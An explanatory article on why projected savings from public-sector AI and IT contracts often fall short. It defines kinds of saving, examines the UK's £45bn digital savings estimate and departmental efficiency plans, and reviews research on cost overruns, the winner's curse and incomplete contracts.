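# Cost-saving claims in public-sector AI contracts and why projected savings often fail to materialise

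## What counts as a saving, and how does an AI contract promise one?

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) and other automation partly to speed up public services and partly to cut their cost. They expect to save money by having software do work that public bodies now pay people to do. The UK public sector is a large target for such savings, employing 6.2 million people at a cost of £260 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key*. The government anticipates £45 billion a year from digital technology and AI, as Dunton (2026) reported in *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’*.

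*Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits UK public spending for Parliament, warns that experience in government and in companies does not yet support the promise of substantial financial savings. Some of the disagreement about savings is about technology, but a good deal of it is about what the word "saving" means. An official who reports a saving may mean that the department spent less or only that its staff had more time, and only lower spending frees money for something else.

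### The systems and the work they replace

Rule-based automation is the oldest kind. A programmer writes down the rules a clerk would follow, and the software applies them to check, for example, whether a form is complete, an income is under the limit or two records match. Buyers want it to take over data entry and routine checking. The NAO's list of AI uses in government includes automated checks on passport and driving-licence applications and copying details from application forms into case-management systems. Plain rules can do much of this work, though people who define AI strictly would not count them as AI.

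Risk scoring replaces the first check, in which an officer reads claims or tax returns to decide which need a closer look. A statistical model, usually built from past cases, scores each new case for likely fraud or error. Staff still have to investigate the high-scoring cases, so a department may justify buying the system by the fraud it stops rather than the jobs it removes.

Generative assistants draft letters, summarise documents and turn recordings of meetings into notes. They replace only the writing and note-taking in a job, and the employee still has to read the result. The UK government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025) list what each department expects to save by 2028-29. In them, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, plans to use AI to draft replies to correspondence so that it can scale back the central team.

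Voice and chat agents answer the public in place of call handlers, and pass callers to a human when they cannot complete the task. The NAO's list of examples does not include them. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, expects a similar effect from its online services, because fewer people will write or call and it will need fewer staff to answer them.

A department may save money by abolishing a post if an AI system does the whole job, but if the system does a tenth of everybody's job, managers also have to reorganise who does what before the department can abolish any posts.

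Auditors have had little time to test the newer kinds of AI. When the NAO surveyed government bodies for a 2024 report, only 37% of respondents had deployed AI, typically for one or two uses. Older automation, such as systems for deciding benefit claims or running payrolls, has a longer record. Governments bought those systems on the same promise, that software would replace staff work and shrink the wage bill, and auditors have since checked whether it did.

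That record is a limited guide to current systems, because the older ones could not make sense of a rambling letter or hold a conversation. A 2026 model might well succeed where a project failed for that reason. But a more capable model is only part of the remedy if the project failed because nobody had measured the old cost, or because the department needed its staff back to correct errors.

### Kinds of saving

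The British definitions come from HM Treasury's *Government Efficiency Framework* (2025). One of its examples is a call centre that handles 5,000 queries a day with half the staff by automating the logging and sorting of queries. To illustrate the definitions with invented numbers, suppose the centre has 100 full-time staff who cost £40,000 each. A supplier offers a system for £3 million up front and £800,000 a year, and tells the department that 50 posts can go.

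| Term | Meaning | In the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The cost and performance of the service without the new system | £4 million a year for 5,000 queries a day |
| Full-time equivalent (FTE) | The work of one full-time employee | Two half-time call handlers make 1 FTE |
| Gross saving | The saving before the costs of buying, running, checking and correcting the system | 50 FTE at £40,000, or £2 million a year |
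| Net saving | The saving after those costs | £3 million over five years, out of £10 million gross |
| Cashable saving | A fall in what the public body spends, which lets the finance ministry cut its budget | The department abolishes 50 posts |
| Non-cashable saving | Staff time or quality gained with no fall in spending | All 100 staff stay and callers wait less |
| Cost avoidance | Forecast spending that did not happen | The department had planned to hire 20 more staff and does not |

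If 35 posts are cut instead of 50, the five-year net saving is zero, even before counting redundancy pay or the wages of anyone who checks the system's work.

Whether a saving is cashable depends less on the software than on what the department does next. HM Treasury calls the distinction "one of choice" because, with the same system, managers can cut the budget and hold output steady, or keep the budget and do more. A supplier can therefore make a cashable saving possible but cannot deliver one, because only the employer can remove the posts. The UK government's *10 Year Efficiency Projections* labels savings cash-releasing (the Treasury's term for cashable) because they "could lead to" lower spending, so the label does not guarantee that spending will fall. The Treasury is stricter about savings that departments report as achieved, which must release cash net of costs, recur every year,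 leave performance no worse and avoid pushing costs onto another public body.

The Ministry of Justice's Justice Transcribe, which writes up probation staff's meetings, is an example of a non-cashable saving. Officials counted 1.2 million meetings between October 2025 and July 2026 and assumed that each summary saves about ten minutes, which gives a total of roughly 200,000 hours (*Justice Transcribe Data*, 2026). They call this figure illustrative. If a full-time employee works about 1,600 hours a year, it equals 125 FTE for a year. The ministry puts no cash value on the time. This makes sense because the Probation Service is short of staff and can use the hours for other work. In March 2025 it was 1,479 FTE probation officers below its target, according to the NAO's *Government must actively manage plan to boost weak probation service performance*. The ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*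 presents the gain as more time for rehabilitative work.

Cost avoidance is the most disputed kind of saving because it depends on a forecast. Under the Treasury's rules, a department that forecast a need for 100 software licences and negotiated the number down to 80 can claim the other 20 as a non-cashable saving, but a department that underspent because it overestimated demand can claim nothing. An outsider may struggle to tell the two cases apart.

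Americans also use the words differently. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, defines cost savings as a reduction in actual spending below the *projected* level, so some of what it calls savings would count in Britain as avoidance. OMB defines cost avoidance as action now that lowers costs later. Both definitions appear in *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. In an earlier review, GAO found that agencies were unsure whether they could report avoided costs, because their instructions did not clearly define "cost savings". The head of the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, objected in 2026 that separating the two understates the benefit. GAO agreed that including avoidance would raise the total, but replied that Congress had asked it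 to report savings.

In the UK government's efficiency plans, a technical efficiency means the same output for less input, or more output for the same input. A call centre that still answers 5,000 queries a day with half the staff has made a technical efficiency. Closing the centre on Fridays would also cut costs, but only by stopping part of its work, which the UK government's *Government Efficiency Framework (GEF) Summary, key definitions and criteria guide* (2025) classes as a "non-efficiency" saving.

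Automation can blur this line unintentionally. Suppose a chat agent gives poor answers and people ring back. Managers call these repeat contacts failure demand, and a department that measures output by the number of queries handled will count them as extra output. The department would see that the service has shrunk only if it measured whether callers got what they needed.

An efficiency total can also include gains that release no cash, because "more for the same" counts as a technical efficiency. The energy department's plan, for instance, includes £19 million a year from staff using AI in everyday tasks, all of which it classes as non-cashable.

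### Ways of paying

Under a fixed price, the department pays an agreed sum for a defined system. The supplier carries the risk that the work costs more than it expected, at least until the department asks for something different. The two sides then negotiate a contract variation, which is an agreed change to the scope, price, dates or service levels.

AI office assistants are usually licensed per user, so the department pays a monthly or yearly fee for each employee who has access. It generally owes the fee whether or not the employee uses the assistant. Per-user pricing also gives the supplier an awkward incentive, since it earns less if the department's headcount falls.

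Under a per-transaction fee, the department pays a set amount for each call, claim or payslip. If the call centre handles 5,000 queries on each of 250 working days, the £800,000 annual charge comes to 64p a query. The department pays less when demand falls, but it also pays for failure demand, such as repeat calls. If repeat calls raise the volume by a quarter, the annual charge rises to £1 million.

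With payment by results, the supplier's fee depends on a measured outcome, which can be the saving itself. American agencies have a similar arrangement called "share-in-savings", under which contractors who find a cheaper way to perform an existing contract keep part of the difference. OMB's *Value Engineering* (2013) set out a revised policy for it, under which agencies subtract their own costs, including administration, before counting a net saving. Both sides must agree on a baseline and a way of measuring against it, which is difficult. Payment by results is the only one of the four models that ties the supplier's income directly to the saving.

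### From pitch to audit

The supplier makes the first claim, which in the call centre example is that 50 posts can go, saving £2 million a year. This is a gross figure that may rest on a trial or on another customer's experience. Departments produce similar figures from their own pilots. The Ministry of Justice, for example, published a 75% reduction in note-taking time from AI transcription in probation. Converting that percentage into pounds requires knowing how long the notes took before and what staff did with the time saved. The NAO worries about an asymmetry between technology companies and the officials who deal with them, and advises government to have someone who can cut through the "hype".

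Officials then adopt the claim in a business case, the document that justifies the purchase by comparing its expected costs and benefits. Under the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), they must compare each option with "business as usual", meaning what would happen without the project. They must also correct for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate cost and time and overestimate benefits, by raising their cost and time estimates and lowering their benefit estimates. They should also work out switching values, the values at which an assumption would make the project no longer worth the money. On a purely financial test, the call centre's switching value is 35 posts.

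This procedure is sound, but it needs a baseline, and the baseline is often weak. The NAO's *Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity* found that some departments know the total cost of a service but lack a detailed understanding of which parts of it have high costs.

The contract may not mention the £2 million. Except in payment-by-results contracts, the supplier typically promises a working system and a level of service, such as a share of calls answered within a minute. It can keep those promises while the department saves nothing. By this point the department has adopted the supplier's claim as its own forecast and taken on the risk that the saving won't materialise.

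Officials then build the forecast saving into the budget, sometimes before the software works. In 2021 HM Treasury set departments' budgets several years ahead and encouraged savings of about 5% on day-to-day spending by 2024-25, according to the NAO's *Cabinet Office functional savings* (2023). The Treasury warns that a department's budget may already assume the savings, so a shortfall could push it over its spending limit. GAO's *DOD Competitive Sourcing* describes an earlier US example, in which the defence department cut operating budgets on the basis of savings it had only projected from outsourcing studies. If the Treasury takes £1.2 million a year out of the call centre's budget (the £2 million less the running charge) and the system arrives a year late, the manager has to find the money for wages elsewhere.

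Inside the department, the budget holder reports progress to the finance team, which is supposed to challenge the figures before the board sees them. The Treasury grades each cashable saving from 0, a basic idea with a savings profile attached, to 5, where actual spending reflects the saving. At level 4, the project has produced everything it set out to produce, but spending may not yet have changed. The budget holder or the project's senior owner signs off the numbers, so the first person to certify a saving may well be the person who championed the purchase. The Treasury also asks for independent scrutiny.

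Auditing is the last step in counting a saving. The UK government's *Government efficiencies and savings (2022/23)* (2025) reports that the government's internal auditors examined the savings claimed for 2022-23. For 2021-22, officials told a UK Parliament committee that £4.4 billion of audited savings were real, of which £3.4 billion were cashable.

External auditors can go further and compare the result with the promise. GAO did this for the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies to replace ageing computer systems. By June 2025, projects that were expected to save $1.06 billion had saved $13.5 million, though nearly all the savings were not due in full until 2027 or later. The six finished projects with at least a year of results are a better test. Two had met their targets or were on course to, and four were not. At the housing department, a mainframe migration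 that officials had expected to save $48 million will save nothing against its baseline. Annual costs fell once the old mainframe had gone, but the costs of moving to the cloud cancelled out the gain. These projects replaced machines more than people, but the same distinction between gross and net savings applies to AI contracts.

GAO could make that comparison because the agencies had written down what they expected, which they do not always do. GAO once recommended that OMB track agencies' planned savings on technology spending as a baseline for actual savings, and OMB answered that it had asked agencies to report only "realized" savings. An auditor who has only the realized savings can confirm that an agency saved something, but cannot tell how much of the planned savings it achieved.

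## How do governments arrive at the savings figures they announce?

Analysts often produce national savings figures by estimating how much of the public-sector workforce's time software could free. They rarely add up suppliers' bids or departments' business cases. The method is quick and works even where nobody has costed the service. It also lets a minister announce a figure in the billions before any department has chosen a system to buy.

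### Staff, time and wages

The usual formula is:

saving = number of staff × share of their time spent on a task × share of the task that software could do × cost of employing them

Analysts then scale the result up to the whole public sector.

A department might have 10,000 staff who cost £40,000 each and who (again with invented numbers) spend 30% of their time on forms and letters. If software could do half of that work, it would free 15% of staff time, equivalent to 1,500 full-time employees or £60 million a year. Across all 6.2 million public employees, the same assumptions give £37 billion a year. If staff instead spend 20% of their time on forms and letters, and software can do 40% of that work, the national figure drops to about £20 billion. An analyst could defend either pair of percentages, even though the resulting estimates differ by £17 billion a year.

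The number of staff is the most reliable figure in the formula, though analysts can overcount by including people who barely do the task. The time staff spend on the task is harder to know because few offices record it. Analysts therefore rely on surveys, job descriptions or a sample of teams, and assume that everyone with the same job title works in roughly the same way.

The share of work that software could do is a judgement. Think tanks and research institutes often break each occupation into a list of tasks and have experts, or a language model, rate whether AI could do each one. These ratings measure only technical possibility, so a rater who marks "drafting replies to complaints" as automatable does not have to consider whether the AI can read the system that holds the complaints, or how long an official would need to check each draft. The ratings also date quickly and may understate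 what AI can do, because a task that looked out of reach in 2024 may be easy for a 2026 model. However, better models raise only this term in the savings calculation.

Governments convert the hours saved into pounds by multiplying them by wages, but the resulting figure doesn't separate cashable from non-cashable savings. If software frees six minutes for each of ten people, the formula gives a saving of one hour's pay, although the department still pays all ten in full. Using average wages can also overstate the savings, since the clerks whose form-filling is automated probably earn less than the average employee.

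Scaling up involves the boldest assumption. Analysts who apply a result from one group of officials to all public-sector workers assume that nurses, teachers and care workers have about as much automatable paperwork as those officials.

The formula leaves out the cost of the system, the share of offices that will adopt it, and the timing. A careful analyst can add all three, but without them the result is a gross saving that assumes every office adopts the system and specifies no date.

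### The UK's £45 billion

The UK government's best-known figure for digital savings comes largely from this kind of reasoning. In January 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* put the gains from fully digitising public services at over £45 billion a year, or 4-7% of public spending. The department described these gains as unrealised "savings and productivity benefits", so the figure included freed time as well as lower spending. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called it a "£45bn jackpot".

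Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes how officials built the figure. It draws on a note that Feryal Clark, then minister for AI and digital government, sent to the chair of a parliamentary committee in April 2025. Of the total, £36 billion comes from simplifying and automating services, £4 billion from moving transactions to cheaper online channels and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error. (The parts come to £46 billion because of rounding.)

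The £36 billion, the part that fits the formula, equals about 14% of the £260 billion the public sector spends on staff, or the work of roughly 860,000 people. Some of it may not be staff time, since a simpler process may also save postage or software, but the department expected the vast majority of the £45 billion to come from reducing manual work. According to Clark's note, AI could also cut "current baseline spend" by 31%. If the £36 billion was calculated from that percentage, the baseline would be about £116 billion, a little under half of the public-sector wage bill.

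Officials regarded £36 billion as the conservative end of a range that ran up to £72 billion. This range probably explains why a single sum was described as "4-7%". Replacing £36 billion with £72 billion raises the overall figure from £46 billion to £82 billion, a ratio of almost 4 to 7. Ministers deserve some credit for quoting the lower number, but both ends of the range are estimates of potential savings, so the public sector could save far less than £36 billion without proving the estimate wrong.

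The £4 billion for online channels requires a different calculation. Analysts typically multiply the number of transactions that could move online by the difference in cost between, say, a phone call and a web form. They have to assume that people who start online also finish there. Defra, the environment department, estimates that 60% of the calls to its contact centre arise from broken or unclear digital pathways, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Such calls are known as failure demand, and a department that moves people to a poor website will get more of them.

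There is also a risk of counting the same saving twice. If an AI agent answers calls for pennies, moving those callers to a website saves very little more, because the department has already saved the call handlers' wages. Officials may have corrected for this overlap, but outsiders cannot tell from the three totals.

The £6 billion depends mostly on how much the government loses to fraud and error and how much of that loss automated checks would prevent, rather than on staff savings. This may be the easiest part to turn into cash because it doesn't require cutting posts, but it is still uncertain because nobody can observe all fraud directly.

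Officials reached these numbers by extrapolating from part of the public sector. Computer Weekly reported that they scaled up results from the Central Digital and Data Office, a technology unit in central government, which had studied central government, the NHS and the police. *Electronic Government* (2025), a written answer to Parliament from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, describes the original work more narrowly, as analysis of the Civil Service combined with case studies.

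The Civil Service employs only about half a million people, many in casework and correspondence. If officials started from the Civil Service alone, they extrapolated from less than a tenth of the public-sector workforce to nearly everyone else. A base that included the NHS would be much broader. In the same answer the department called its method "bottom-up", which may be fair for the offices it studied, but the figure is top-down for schools and councils.

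### No date, no cost, no cashable share

Clark's note set no timetable beyond "the long term". An annual saving is hard to use without a date, because saving £45 billion a year by 2030 is very different from reaching that figure by 2050.

Officials also had not worked out how much investment the savings would require. Clark acknowledged that it would be a lot, and that departments had yet to help establish the cost. According to the 2025 review, public bodies spend about £26 billion a year on technology, around 30% less than comparable organisations. Catching up would take some £11 billion more every year. That is a quarter of the promised gain, and full digitisation might need more or less.

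The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology told Parliament only that it expected "a sizable proportion" of the benefits to be cashable, with exact figures varying by domain and profession. That might mean a fifth of the benefits (£9 billion a year) or four-fifths (£36 billion a year).

The Treasury distanced itself from the £45 billion figure. In April 2025, a parliamentarian asked whether the government had included it in its spring fiscal plans or in the official forecasts. The Treasury minister Lord Livermore (2025), in *Electronic Government*, replied that the sum represented long-term potential and that it was for the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent forecaster, to judge the fiscal effects of policy. After the June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets, the Treasury was asked why the figure was missing. Darren Jones (2025), answering for the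 Treasury in *Public Sector*, called it "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits".

The Treasury was sensible not to cut budgets in advance, but this leaves ministers announcing a savings figure that the Treasury considers too uncertain to use.

Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told a committee of MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess", because what it tries to estimate is so hard to measure. Computer Weekly reported her as saying that some of the savings are easy to make early on, where officials can automate a large task without first replacing old computer systems. She said much of the rest consists of small savings that take a lot of work. A team might spend a year and a half saving 1%, when the same people could have done something more valuable. She doubted that anyone would ever be able to announce that the government had reached the £45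 billion.

If Gilbert is right, the average saving per task is a poor guide to the saving from the next task. A department that starts with the easy tasks and finds them profitable has learned little about the long tail of remaining tasks, and it may do best to stop well short of "full potential". The £45 billion would then exceed the amount worth pursuing, even if every number behind it were correct.

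At the same hearing, Richard Pope, a consultant and former civil servant, objected that people had come to treat AI as a synonym for savings. He also saw opportunities in better service design and ordinary digital processes. The £45 billion includes these. If a department deletes half the questions on a form, it saves staff time without using AI, and that time counts towards the £36 billion.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which heard them, was harsher in its final report. *Rewiring the state* (2026) lists "Hype" among four barriers to digital government and gives the "supposed" £45 billion as its example. The MPs argued that optimistic projections confuse and demoralise civil servants and teach them that over-optimism, rather than achievement, is rewarded. Rewarding over-optimism may do more harm than any single wrong figure, because officials who see a large estimate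 get attention have a reason to produce another.

The government said in its October 2026 reply that it cannot publish what departments and public bodies spend on digital transformation each year because its financial systems do not allow it (UK Parliament, *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation*, 2026). Without that figure, nobody can work out a net saving for the public sector as a whole.

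Officials promised in April 2025 to publish a detailed methodology "in due course", and Clark's note mentioned plans to publish peer-reviewed findings. Neither seems to have appeared by December 2026. Ministers have meanwhile abolished the department that made the estimate.

The UK government now expects AI to add £120 billion to the economy by 2030, less than a third of an earlier £400 billion estimate. In November 2026 the UK's AI minister wrote that the earlier estimate came from a report commissioned by Google, according to *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026). Both figures are estimates of economic growth rather than public-sector savings, but the larger one came from a company that sells AI.

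### What departments have committed to

Departments promised much less than the £45 billion when they had to set figures against their own budgets. In the Departmental Efficiency Plans of June 2025, the UK government committed them to gains of about £13.8 billion a year by 2028-29, or 4% of their planned day-to-day spending. Unlike the £45 billion, this total has a deadline, excludes the cost of investment and is accompanied by a target for each department.

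The two figures are consistent because the larger one covers more of the public sector and has no end date. But the £13.8 billion includes efficiencies of every kind, most of which have little to do with AI. The largest saving in the defence ministry's plan, £334 million a year, comes from buying back more than 36,000 family homes it used to rent.

About two-thirds of the total, £9.1 billion, is for health, and nearly all of that depends on the NHS raising its productivity by 2% a year, compared with 0.6% before the pandemic. The health department left out gross figures because it was still refining the details, so a large part of this commitment is a top-down projection. The NHS will keep and reinvest the gains.

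Only four entries in the plans put a separate sum on AI, and three of those combine it with other automation.

| Department | What the sum covers | Gain a year by 2028-29 | Department's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Staff using AI for everyday tasks | £19 million, all non-cashable | £157 million |
| Science and technology | AI and automation | £7 million | £32 million |
| Environment | AI and automation in registration, licensing and approvals | £7 million | £144 million |
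| Treasury | AI and automation | £6 million | £13 million |

Together they come to £39 million, or 0.3% of the £13.8 billion. Almost half of the £39 million is the energy department's freed staff time, which leaves £20 million that might lower spending.

AI's real share is certainly larger, because other departments include it in broader programmes. The work and pensions department, for example, expects £177 million a year from digital improvements that include AI. The housing department expects AI to save 500,000 staff hours a year, roughly the work of 310 full-time employees, but gives no separate cash value for those hours. The plans therefore do not show how much the government expects to save from AI.

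The science department, which announced the £45 billion figure, planned in its own entry to be an "exemplar" for modern digital government, with AI improving productivity in functions that employ about 81% of its staff. It expected a net cost of £1 million in the first year, then gains of £1 million in the second and £7 million in the third. That last figure is a little over 1% of its day-to-day budget. Three years is a short time, and not all of the budget goes on staff. Even so, a department full of desk workers and enthusiastic about AI expected a much smaller gain for itself than the 4-7% it projected for the public sector.

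The first results since then are also modest. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) reports £9.2 billion of efficiencies, of which £366 million (4%) came under technology and digital transformation. Some digital gains are probably counted elsewhere, because £2.4 billion has no breakdown and "policy and service redesign" includes digital redesign. Among the examples given, HM Revenue and Customs saved about £26 million by retiring old systems and cutting back on software licences and hosting, and the Department for Work and Pensions saved £24 million by improving its online services so that fewer people called. Departments supplied these figures, and the NAO has not audited them.

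The Treasury described this publication as a one-off. From 2026-27, large departments will report their efficiencies in their own annual accounts. The Institute for Government's *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* urges the chancellor to publish as much detail as the previous government did.

### American benefits without amounts

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses that describe the expected benefits of each one. In principle, analysts could use these to make a bottom-up estimate, adding up the savings from each system.

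In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) followed the US inventory through three editions, as it grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. They searched 2,821 statements of benefits in the 2025 edition for words associated with particular aims. Efficiency words, such as "faster", "workload" and "productivity", appeared in 1,260 statements (44.7%). Words about accuracy or consistency appeared in 15%, and only 13 statements mentioned equity or fairness.

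A keyword search cannot distinguish a vague hope from a documented saving, so an agency that promised "faster processing" would count the same as one that had cut its spending by $2 million. Das and colleagues did not report how many agencies gave an amount. The form gave agencies little encouragement to provide one, since none of its 36 fields is for the cost of the system, the cost of the work it replaces or the money saved. The 2025 edition also dropped the 2024 questions about access to computing resources and developer tools.

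Some entries do suggest where the freed time would go. One described an office as "already operating lean", and another said staff were "overburdened by manual document handling". Managers in such offices would probably use the extra hours to catch up on work, so the saving would be non-cashable.

The inventory also shows why savings projections need to account for adoption. Das and colleagues traced 543 uses that agencies were still planning or developing in 2024. By 2025 agencies had deployed 75 of them and retired 128, and about half were still in development. A projection that counted savings from all 543 would have included many systems that agencies dropped within a year.

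The most common tools are the hardest to assess. In a separate 2025 file on commercial AI, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose office assistant. Agencies recorded only whether they used such products for each of 20 common tasks, and did not have to describe any individual use.

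## Why do bids and business cases promise more than they deliver?

Bids and business cases tend to promise too much, even though each covers one system in one service and so should be more accurate than an estimate that scales a percentage up to 6.2 million employees. This is partly because people are hopeful and sometimes dishonest. But a buyer who chooses between honest estimates will also be disappointed on average, and no contract can specify everything the buyer wants.

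Researchers have measured overspending far more often than missing savings, but overspending reduces net savings. In the call centre example, the system costs £3 million up front and the department expects a net saving of £3 million over five years. If the up-front cost doubles, the net saving disappears, even if the department cuts all 50 posts as planned.

### The record of IT projects

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared the actual and estimated costs of 4,677 IT projects that companies and public bodies completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project came in on budget, and overruns were about as common as underruns. But the mean overrun was 80%, and in the public sector it was 110%.

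A few extreme cost overruns explain the gap between the median and the mean. The worst was on a minor job to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. That job alone adds about six percentage points to the mean.

About one project in ten cost more than twice its estimate. Above that point, overruns roughly follow a power law, a curve whose tail thins out slowly. The share of these projects that exceed *k* times their estimate is (*k*/2)^−1.3, which implies that 41% cost more than four times the estimate and 12% more than ten times. If overruns followed a bell curve, as managers often assume, such projects would hardly ever happen. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect the cause is that IT components depend on one another, so a fault in one sets off faults in the rest. An AI agent that reads from a decades-old benefits system has many such dependencies.

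The newer figures are similar. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) reports a mean overrun of 73% across 5,360 IT projects, 18% of which exceeded their budgets by more than 50%. Roads overran by 15% on average and solar farms by 1%. The two IT samples are almost the same size and probably overlap, so the newer figure only weakly confirms the earlier one. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* compares 23 project types and finds that only IT has a tail so heavy that the fitted curve has no finite mean, which implies that the average overrun would keep rising as researchers added projects. The 2022 curve did have a finite mean. Given this disagreement, neither 73% nor 80% is a dependable allowance for a finance team to use.

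The true record may well be worse, because only 29 of the 367 firms approached for the 2022 study took part, presumably the better-organised ones, and the data exclude cancelled projects. But these were mostly projects to build or install a system. A department that buys licences for an office assistant has less to build, so less can overrun.

### Optimism or deceit?

Flyvbjerg attributes such overpromising to optimism bias, which is an honest mistake, and to strategic misrepresentation, in which a project's promoters deliberately understate its cost or overstate its benefits to get it approved. Either can produce the same overstated savings in a business case.

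Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, examined 258 transport projects and found that 86% cost more than estimated, and that the average overrun across all the projects was 28%. They argued that honest errors would run in both directions, and concluded that the pattern was "best explained by strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying". They said this was not final proof, because they had not asked the forecasters about their intentions. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes two interview studies by other researchers, one British and one American, in which officials, planners and consultants talked about deliberate misrepresentation.

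The IT figures fit the accusation of deliberate underestimation less well. If promoters routinely understated costs, the median IT project would run over budget, and it doesn't. The 2022 data look more consistent with promoters failing to anticipate disasters than with routine lying.

Other academics have attacked the deception claim. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called Flyvbjerg's research "akin to being fake news", according to TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*. Flyvbjerg, Ansar, Budzier and 11 others replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018), criticising the mixing of inconsistent baselines and the removal of outliers.

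Part of this dispute is about which estimate to compare with the final cost. Flyvbjerg uses the estimate decision-makers had when they approved the project, while some critics prefer the contract price, which comes later and is usually closer to the final cost. Flyvbjerg's choice seems right for a savings claim, because ministers approve the purchase based on the business case.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) argue in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that an overrun cannot prove deceit, though they accept that deceit happens. Suppose a department has ten possible projects that would each cost £10 million, and its analysts make honest estimates, some too high and some too low. If the department approves the three that look cheapest, those three will overrun on average, even though the ten estimates were right on average. The other seven estimates were too high on average, but nobody finds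 out because the department never builds those projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that this happens whenever estimates influence the choice, and that a stricter test for approval makes the average overrun larger.

*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) offers a rough rule: bias is probably optimism on small projects that senior managers ignore, and mainly political on big projects that matter to the leadership. This is a proposition rather than a finding, but it seems sensible. If a local office overstates the savings from an AI pilot, the cause is likely to be optimism, whereas the savings from a national programme that a minister has already announced may be overstated for political reasons.

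### The winner's curse

The same statistical problem arises when a department chooses between suppliers. Suppose a system will cost 100 to build whoever wins the contract. Five suppliers estimate the cost correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 88. If the suppliers bid what they expect to spend and the department takes the cheapest bid, the winner will tend to be the firm that underestimated most, and it will lose about 12. Economists call this the winner's curse. It gets worse with more bidders and more uncertainty about the cost.

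| Number of bidders | Average lowest estimate, standard deviation 10 | Average lowest estimate, standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94 | 89 |
| 5 | 88 | 77 |
| 10 | 85 | 69 |
| 35 | 79 | 58 |

Suppliers can protect themselves by bidding more cautiously when they have more rivals. In the five-bidder case, each would have to add about 13% to its estimate to break even on the contracts it wins. But Magne Jørgensen, a software researcher at Norway's Simula Research Laboratory, reports in *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates* that he has commonly seen firms bid as usual or more aggressively when they face many rivals.

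Jørgensen's team tested the idea by inviting 35 firms to bid a fixed price for the same software project and then hiring four of them to build it. They chose three with price as an important criterion, and those firms overran their cost estimates by 130% to 174%. They chose the fourth mainly for its competence, and it overran by 15%. Four firms are a very small sample, but experiments in which several suppliers build the same system are rare.

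The expensive bid was not necessarily the better deal. The competent firm charged more than seven times as much as the cheapest one, so the cheapest could have spent nearly three times its own price and still cost less than half as much. But the cheapest firm's software was of lower quality, and the lower the bid, the more work the client had to put into supervision.

A low bid can also be a sign that the bidder knows too little about the work. In the same study, firms with relevant experience bid 60% more on average than firms without it, and firms that had helped to draw up the requirements early on bid 70% more than those that arrived later. Buyers can push bids lower still by calling a job a "minor extension", hinting at future work, or revealing a low budget, which bidders then drift towards.

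Jørgensen, in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, gives a formula for the size of the curse when bidders are right on average:

expected overrun, as a share of the average estimate = (1 − *r* × *s*) × (1 − *w*)

Here *r* is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, *s* is the spread of actual effort divided by the spread of the estimates, and *w* is the winning estimate divided by the average one. Suppose the average estimate is 100 days, the winning estimate is 50, *r* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.5. The formula gives 0.7 × 0.5, or 35% of the average estimate, so the buyer should expect the job to take 85 days rather than 50. The winner is faster than average, but by much less than its estimate implies.

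Jørgensen studied 111,487 small jobs on an online marketplace for programmers. Among suppliers with the same record, projects failed 9% more often when clients chose a bid 25% below the average than when they paid the average price. Most of these jobs cost a few hundred dollars, so the exact figure means little for a government contract, but the direction is what the theory predicts.

The supplier bears these losses if the price is fixed. Even then, accepting a bid that is too low works for the buyer only if the contract specifies what the supplier has to deliver.

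### What a contract leaves out

Contracts for services are incomplete, meaning they cannot cover every aspect of quality or everything that might happen. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models how this affects a contractor's incentives. In the model, whoever runs a service can look for ways to cut costs, which may damage quality, and ways to improve quality. A private contractor keeps what it saves by cutting costs and does not bear the harm to quality, so it cuts too far. It has less reason to improve quality, because it has to persuade the government to pay for improvements and keeps only part of the gain. A public manager needs approval for either kind of change and gets little of the benefit, so has only a weak incentive to pursue either.

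In the model, contractors are the better choice where cost-cutting does little harm, and public employees are better where it does a lot. The main example is prisons, where a contractor can save money by hiring fewer guards or training them less.

A call centre has a similar problem. The department can require the software to answer within a minute, but it will struggle to write a clause that requires the software to solve the caller's problem. At £4 million a year for 1.25 million queries, a human answer costs £3.20. If the supplier also employs the call handlers, it saves roughly that much whenever the software closes a query instead of passing it to one of them. Closing an extra 10% of queries is worth about £400,000 a year to the supplier, even if doing so adds to failure demand. A supplier may not act on this incentive, particularly if it hopes to win the next contract.

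A supplier that has bid too low is more tempted to cut quality. Jørgensen argues that software contracts fix the price but don't fully specify the product, so a firm facing a loss can deliver something worse and still comply. He calls this "the client's curse", because the client is then harmed by the winner's curse, in which the winning bid is too low to be profitable.

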